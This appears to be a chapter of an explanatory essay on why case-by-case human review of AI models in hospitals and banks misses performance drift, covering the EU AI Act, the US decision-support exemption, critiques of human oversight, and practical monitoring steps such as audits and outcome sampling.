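The hospital with the new scanner will compare its X-rays from before and after the purchase only if that is somebody's job. Many rules on AI instead assign people to check each decision before it takes effect. The European Union's AI Act requires both kinds of checking, in separate articles. An American exemption for medical software relies on the professional to check each recommendation and doesn't require anyone to count errors.

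### The European AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest duties to *high-risk* systems, which include software that assesses credit applicants and many AI medical devices. *Providers* are the companies that develop these systems, and *deployers* are the organizations that use them, such as our bank and hospital. Most of the duties have not started. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start date for credit assessment to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives August 2, 2028 as the start date for AI in medical devices.

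The current text of Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to supply a system in a way that lets the people overseeing it do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate (European Commission, *Article 14*). The next table applies these five things to the ward doctor.

| What overseers must be able to do | Whether one patient is enough |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance | Yes for a temperature of 98 in a Celsius column, no for a positive predictive value that has fallen from 30% to 15% |
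| Stay aware that people tend to over-rely on a system's output | She can know about the tendency, but only her record over many patients shows whether she has it |
| Interpret the output correctly | No, because she needs to know how often patients with a score of 31 currently have sepsis |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation | Yes |
| Stop the system | Yes for pressing the button, usually no for knowing when to press it |

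Article 14 does not require overseers to work from single cases, so a hospital could give the duty to detect unexpected performance to an analyst with a control chart, who could do it properly. But the hospital could also name the ward doctor as its only overseer, and a doctor working from single cases cannot see most unexpected performance.

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera to a list, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. If each of them wrongly accepts one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in a hundred. This protects the people on camera, but it doesn't show whether the system has started producing twice as many false matches unless someone counts the rejections.

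The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must ensure that the input data they control are sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, which nobody can judge from one record. They must also monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

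This monitoring duty doesn't rely on degradation being visible in single cases, but what it requires depends on the provider, because deployers monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions required only that a clinician check each alert, a hospital could follow them exactly and never calculate an error rate. Banks fulfill the duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law, so how much they measure performance across cases depends on those rules and on their supervisors. In the United States, for example, bank regulators asked banks in 2011 guidance to compare their models' predictions with actual outcomes.

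Deployers must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be long enough for sepsis alerts, whose outcomes doctors know within days. The loan officer makes 50 loans at a stated risk of 3% in six months, but none of them will have reached two years by the end of that period. A bank that deleted its logs after six months would lose the predictions before it could check them. Under the Act, banks must keep their logs with the records that financial services law requires, which may mean a longer period.

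The European Commission's *Article 72* comes closest to population-level monitoring. It requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. A provider can pool cases from every customer, as TPP could have done with the 2,600 practices that used its heart-risk calculator. But the outcomes are in the customers' records, and under the article, deployers only "may" provide data. Without outcomes, a provider can still monitor inputs and scores, but these do not reveal every shift.

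The monitoring must also let the provider check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight. So a provider should, in principle, find out whether that oversight still works, for instance by measuring how many wrong alerts doctors reject. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, but it is less clear when the monitoring duty begins. The law firm Steptoe describes the postponement as covering Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 14 and 26. The monitoring duty is in Article 72, which belongs to Chapter IX, so it may apply earlier, although the requirements that providers would check against do not apply yet.

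### The American exemption for decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates much medical software as a device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images or signals, and it must let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

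The condition works for software that matches a patient to a published guideline, because the doctor can read the guideline herself. It also helps with some faults in a model's inputs, such as the lost lactate result. But a prediction depends on how often similar patients had the outcome in the past, and she cannot tell from one patient whether that rate still holds. EuroSCORE's formula is public, so a surgeon in 2011 could have recalculated any patient's score by hand. She would have found correct arithmetic and sensible risk factors, but the model predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred that year.

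The exemption therefore treats review of single cases as a sufficient safeguard. Software that qualifies is not a medical device, so the FDA's device rules, including the manufacturer's duty to report serious malfunctions, do not apply to it. A hospital may still monitor such software, but the exemption does not require it.

### Arguments against human oversight and for it

Legal scholars had criticized rules of this kind before the AI Act took its final form. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect. Green also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms easier to adopt, because having a person involved is reassuring. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of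 oversight works before they use an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to democratic review.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often require a person without deciding what the person is for. The person might be there to correct errors, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, take the blame or simply slow the process down. Someone who can do one of these things may be badly placed to do another. They also warn against assuming that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both. The ward doctor is well placed to correct errors about her own patients. Detecting a decline in the model's performance is another task, and a rule that only requires "human oversight" does not separate the two.

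*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes Article 14's second item, awareness of over-reliance. It argues that this requirement will be hard to enforce, and that the Act puts most of the responsibility on providers although people's work context also causes over-reliance.

Much of this criticism concerns human weaknesses, such as inattention and deference, which training or better software might reduce. The argument about distribution shift doesn't depend on those weaknesses. A doctor who never tired and never deferred to the software would still not know the base rate or the outcomes of patients on other wards. Making doctors more aware of automation bias might improve their decisions about individual patients, but it would not give them that information.

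The case for human review starts with those individual decisions. The reviewer knows things that the model does not, and she can dismiss an alert for a man who is dehydrated and has no infection. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss. He may need a CT scan even if software correctly reports his chest X-ray as normal, and a report based on the X-ray alone could miss this. The reviewer also answers for the decision. British law currently requires a human operator to sign off each report, and Nash and colleagues note that no established framework sets out who is accountable when AI makes the error.

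Review can also limit the harm from a shift that nobody has noticed. Suppose the loan officer, by talking to applicants, recognizes and refuses a third of those who would default. While the true risk at a score of 3% is 3%, he reduces defaults from 30 to 20 per 1,000 applicants. After the risk rises to 4.5%, he reduces them from 45 to 30. The shift then adds ten defaults per 1,000 applicants instead of 15.

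But his refusals also hide the shift, because the bank still sees a default rate of about 3%, as in the earlier example of the 200 applicants. He is valuable in each case, as the defense argues, but the critics are right that his presence may wrongly reassure the bank.

### How reviews can supply the missing data

The officer's refusals rose from ten to 15 per 1,000 applicants, which is evidence of a shift that doesn't show in the defaults. A bank needs about 2,700 applications to detect that rise, by the method from the section on single outcomes. Fifty officers who each handle 100 applications a year would handle that many in six or seven months, whereas the bank would wait more than two years for enough completed loans. The bank has to record each refusal, the score and the officer's reason. It also has to find out why refusals rose, because officers who had read about a recession might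 have become stricter.

The same idea applies to doctors who reject a model's answers, but hospitals would need fewer reviews to detect a drop in accuracy if doctors recorded their own judgment before the software showed its answer. In the earlier example, when the model's accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, the reviewer went from disagreeing with it in 26% of the cases she felt sure about to 42%. About 50 cases are enough to detect that change. If she sees the model's answer first and gives in to it half the times she would have disagreed, the rise is only from 13% to 21%, and detecting it takes about 120 cases.

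#### Audits by independent readers

Radiology departments already use independent judgments in *discrepancy audits*, which compare different readings of the same image and examine the disagreements. Nash and colleagues consider letting AI report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, which might help a country that is about 30% short of radiologists. They point out that discrepancy audits would then be impossible, because there would be no radiologist's reading to compare with the AI's. Removing the reviewer therefore removes a source of data about the model as well as a check on each patient's result.

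One proposal is for radiologists to report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. Studies of software set up to clear normal X-rays found that it caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but cleared only 28% to 67% of normal ones. If 300 of every 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, and the software catches 99% of those and clears half of the normal ones, it clears 353 X-rays, three of them wrongly. If it begins to catch only 98%, it wrongly clears six. Detecting that change takes about 930 audited X-rays, or three months at ten a day. A department where radiologists still read all of the cleared X-rays, say 100 a day, would have the same evidence in about nine days.

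Radiologists make mistakes too. If the auditing radiologist wrongly found something in 3% of normal X-rays, those false findings would outnumber the software's real errors, and the audit would need about 3,600 X-rays instead of 930. A second radiologist could settle the cases where the first disagreed with the software, which would be only about four of every 100 audited images.

The audit should also hide the software's answer. A radiologist who receives a list of X-rays that the AI has called normal knows the software's answer for every one. The department can avoid this by mixing the audited X-rays into her ordinary work. Nash and colleagues also recommend a mixed list, but their concern is that radiologists who rarely see normal images may lose their sense of what normal looks like.

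#### Reports from staff

Audits measure how often a model is wrong, and staff reports can describe how it goes wrong. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed a specialist in hospital data systems for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. The specialist imagined a tool that works badly for middle-aged Muslim women. One nurse might notice a failure and another might notice one months later, but each would take it for an isolated incident because she sees few such patients.

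A shared register could connect these incidents. If ten wards each treated six patients a year from a small group, and a tool failed for 40% of them instead of the usual 10%, each ward would see two or three failures a year instead of one at most. The hospital would see 24 instead of six, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But the hospital would have to know how many patients from the group it had treated, and staff would have to report the failures. Nash and colleagues expect adverse event reports alone to be insufficient, because staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

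#### People who can explain an alarm

Front-line staff are also useful after a statistical test has raised an alarm. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven group discussions with 37 people who work with predictive models at six organizations in banking, financial technology, e-commerce and industrial technology. Participants said they could easily see a measure change but had trouble telling whether something had broken, because measures also move for ordinary reasons. To find out, they asked business analysts, who might know about a marketing campaign or a supply problem.

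Without that knowledge, the automatic response can do harm. One team described retraining a model on data that included a temporary event. The model adapted to the event, and its performance fell after the event had passed. On our ward, a doctor might know that the extra alerts come from a flu outbreak that will be over in a month, and her hospital would then be wise to wait before retraining the sepsis model.

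Breaking the figures down by group can also help identify the cause. One team found that predictions had changed in all of its customer groups at once, with more false positives in some and more false negatives in others. Outside events tend to affect only some groups, so the team suspected an internal fault, and found that a system it depended on had failed. Another team tested its decisions by making predictions for a small share of cases and not acting on them, as described in the section on late outcomes. Other teams could not do this because of regulation or because the losses would have been too great.

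Colleagues often report problems as well. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," said one participant, whose team hears from them when a result looks wrong. Such reports are good at catching strange outputs, like the Thai characters in Claude's answers, but less good at catching gradual losses. The same team once used a data filter that wrongly excluded a quarter of its records, and thought it took a few months to notice the error.

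### Who monitors models now

Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, mostly in the United States, including ten specialists in clinical data systems, three clinicians and three computer scientists. Nearly all of them knew that models deteriorate, and most could describe specific failures, but nearly all of those failures had been discovered by chance. In one hospital, a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher remarked that the data made no sense. Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured monitoring program, even at large academic hospitals that were building AI themselves. An informatics chief at one of these hospitals recalled that about five years earlier nobody monitored anything, and that the first improvement was to check each model once a year. With yearly checks, a shift that begins just after one check can go unnoticed for a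 year.

Owens and colleagues call this a *responsibility vacuum*. One computer scientist doubted that monitoring was a researcher's job, thought hospital IT departments were too busy with old software, and saw no existing role that fitted. Clinicians often end up as the last safeguard, although they usually lack the time and AI expertise. A legal expert compared this to a soccer team that takes every player except the goalkeeper off the field.

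Owens and colleagues also describe the lack of monitoring as partly strategic, because hospitals do not want to be left behind and may escape liability for harm they never knew about. Their evidence for this motive is limited, since they interviewed 21 people whom they found through personal contacts, academic websites and referrals. Lack of money and staff would produce the same result, and several participants mentioned both. All the participants did some academic research, so the interviews may also make hospitals look better prepared than they are. One participant worried most about small community hospitals, where a model might fail without anyone noticing.

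Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found post-deployment monitoring plans for only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA. They describe the usual practice as clinicians occasionally checking average performance by hand, which can miss a decline in a small group of patients.

Supervisors have long asked banks to check their models, but monitoring varied among the two banks and one financial technology company in the group discussions by Leest and colleagues. They rated the company's monitoring as advanced and one bank's as intermediate. Two teams at the other bank were at an early stage, which meant mostly manual work and basic tracking that teams rarely acted on. Across all seven discussions, six teams tracked their models' predictions, and four tracked business outcomes such as losses prevented. The sample is small, and people who volunteer to discuss monitoring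 probably care about it more than most.

### What a bank or hospital would have to add

Neither our bank nor our hospital needs to give up case-by-case review. Each would have to build the following around it.

1. Make one person responsible for each model. American hospital laboratories already work this way, as one of Owens and colleagues' interviewees explained. Each must appoint a director who answers for how its tests perform locally, even when the FDA has approved them. The person needs a deputy, because trained staff often leave for better-paid jobs and take their knowledge of the model with them.

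2. Record every case in full. The record should include the values the model received, its output and version, the reviewer's decision and reason, and any treatment that followed. The hospital needs the treatment to interpret an alert that no illness followed. The bank needs to keep the record until the loan ends, and ideally for several years more, so that it has a history to compare with.

3. Write down what is normal. For the sepsis model, this means the share of patients with an alert, the share of alerts that doctors reject, the positive predictive value and the specificity for each age group. It also means how much each of these varies from month to month. The figures should come from the hospital's own patients and from a period when someone has confirmed that the model works.

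4. Collect judgments and outcomes for a random sample, including cases the model did not flag. In the Boston data, about 1.5% of patients without an alert developed sepsis. If a hospital wanted to notice a doubling of that share, it would have to examine about 510 such charts. At 50 charts a month and 15 minutes a chart, that is about 12 hours of a doctor's time each month, and detection takes ten months. With 200 charts a month it takes about two and a half months and 50 hours of work in each. The bank can have a second officer assess some applications without seeing the score, track early missed payments and approve a few applicants it would normally refuse.

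5. Test for changes on a fixed schedule. Dolin and colleagues would test the data first, then performance, and then look for the groups affected. The first step has to include outcomes as well as inputs, since concept drift may leave the inputs unchanged. If outcomes are not available yet, a reassuring result covers only part of the question.

6. Take each alarm to the people who do the work. The ward doctor may know that a cancer unit has opened, and the laboratory manager that the hospital has bought a new analyzer. Someone should enter such events in a dated list when they happen, because a participant in the group discussions complained that nobody automatically compares changes in the software with changes in the predictions.

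7. Decide in advance when to pause the model, and who can order it. Dolin and colleagues distinguish a fall from the earlier level from a fall below a fixed minimum, and a hospital needs limits for both. Suppose it tolerates a drop of five points in positive predictive value and resets its baseline every year. The value could then slide from 30% to 26%, 22% and 18% over three years without ever breaking the rule. A minimum of 20% would catch the decline in the third year.

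8. Find the people whom the fault affected. TPP's recalculation from current data could not always show which past scores had been wrong. A hospital that has kept the original inputs can correct them where they were wrong, run the repaired model on them and see which past scores would have been different.
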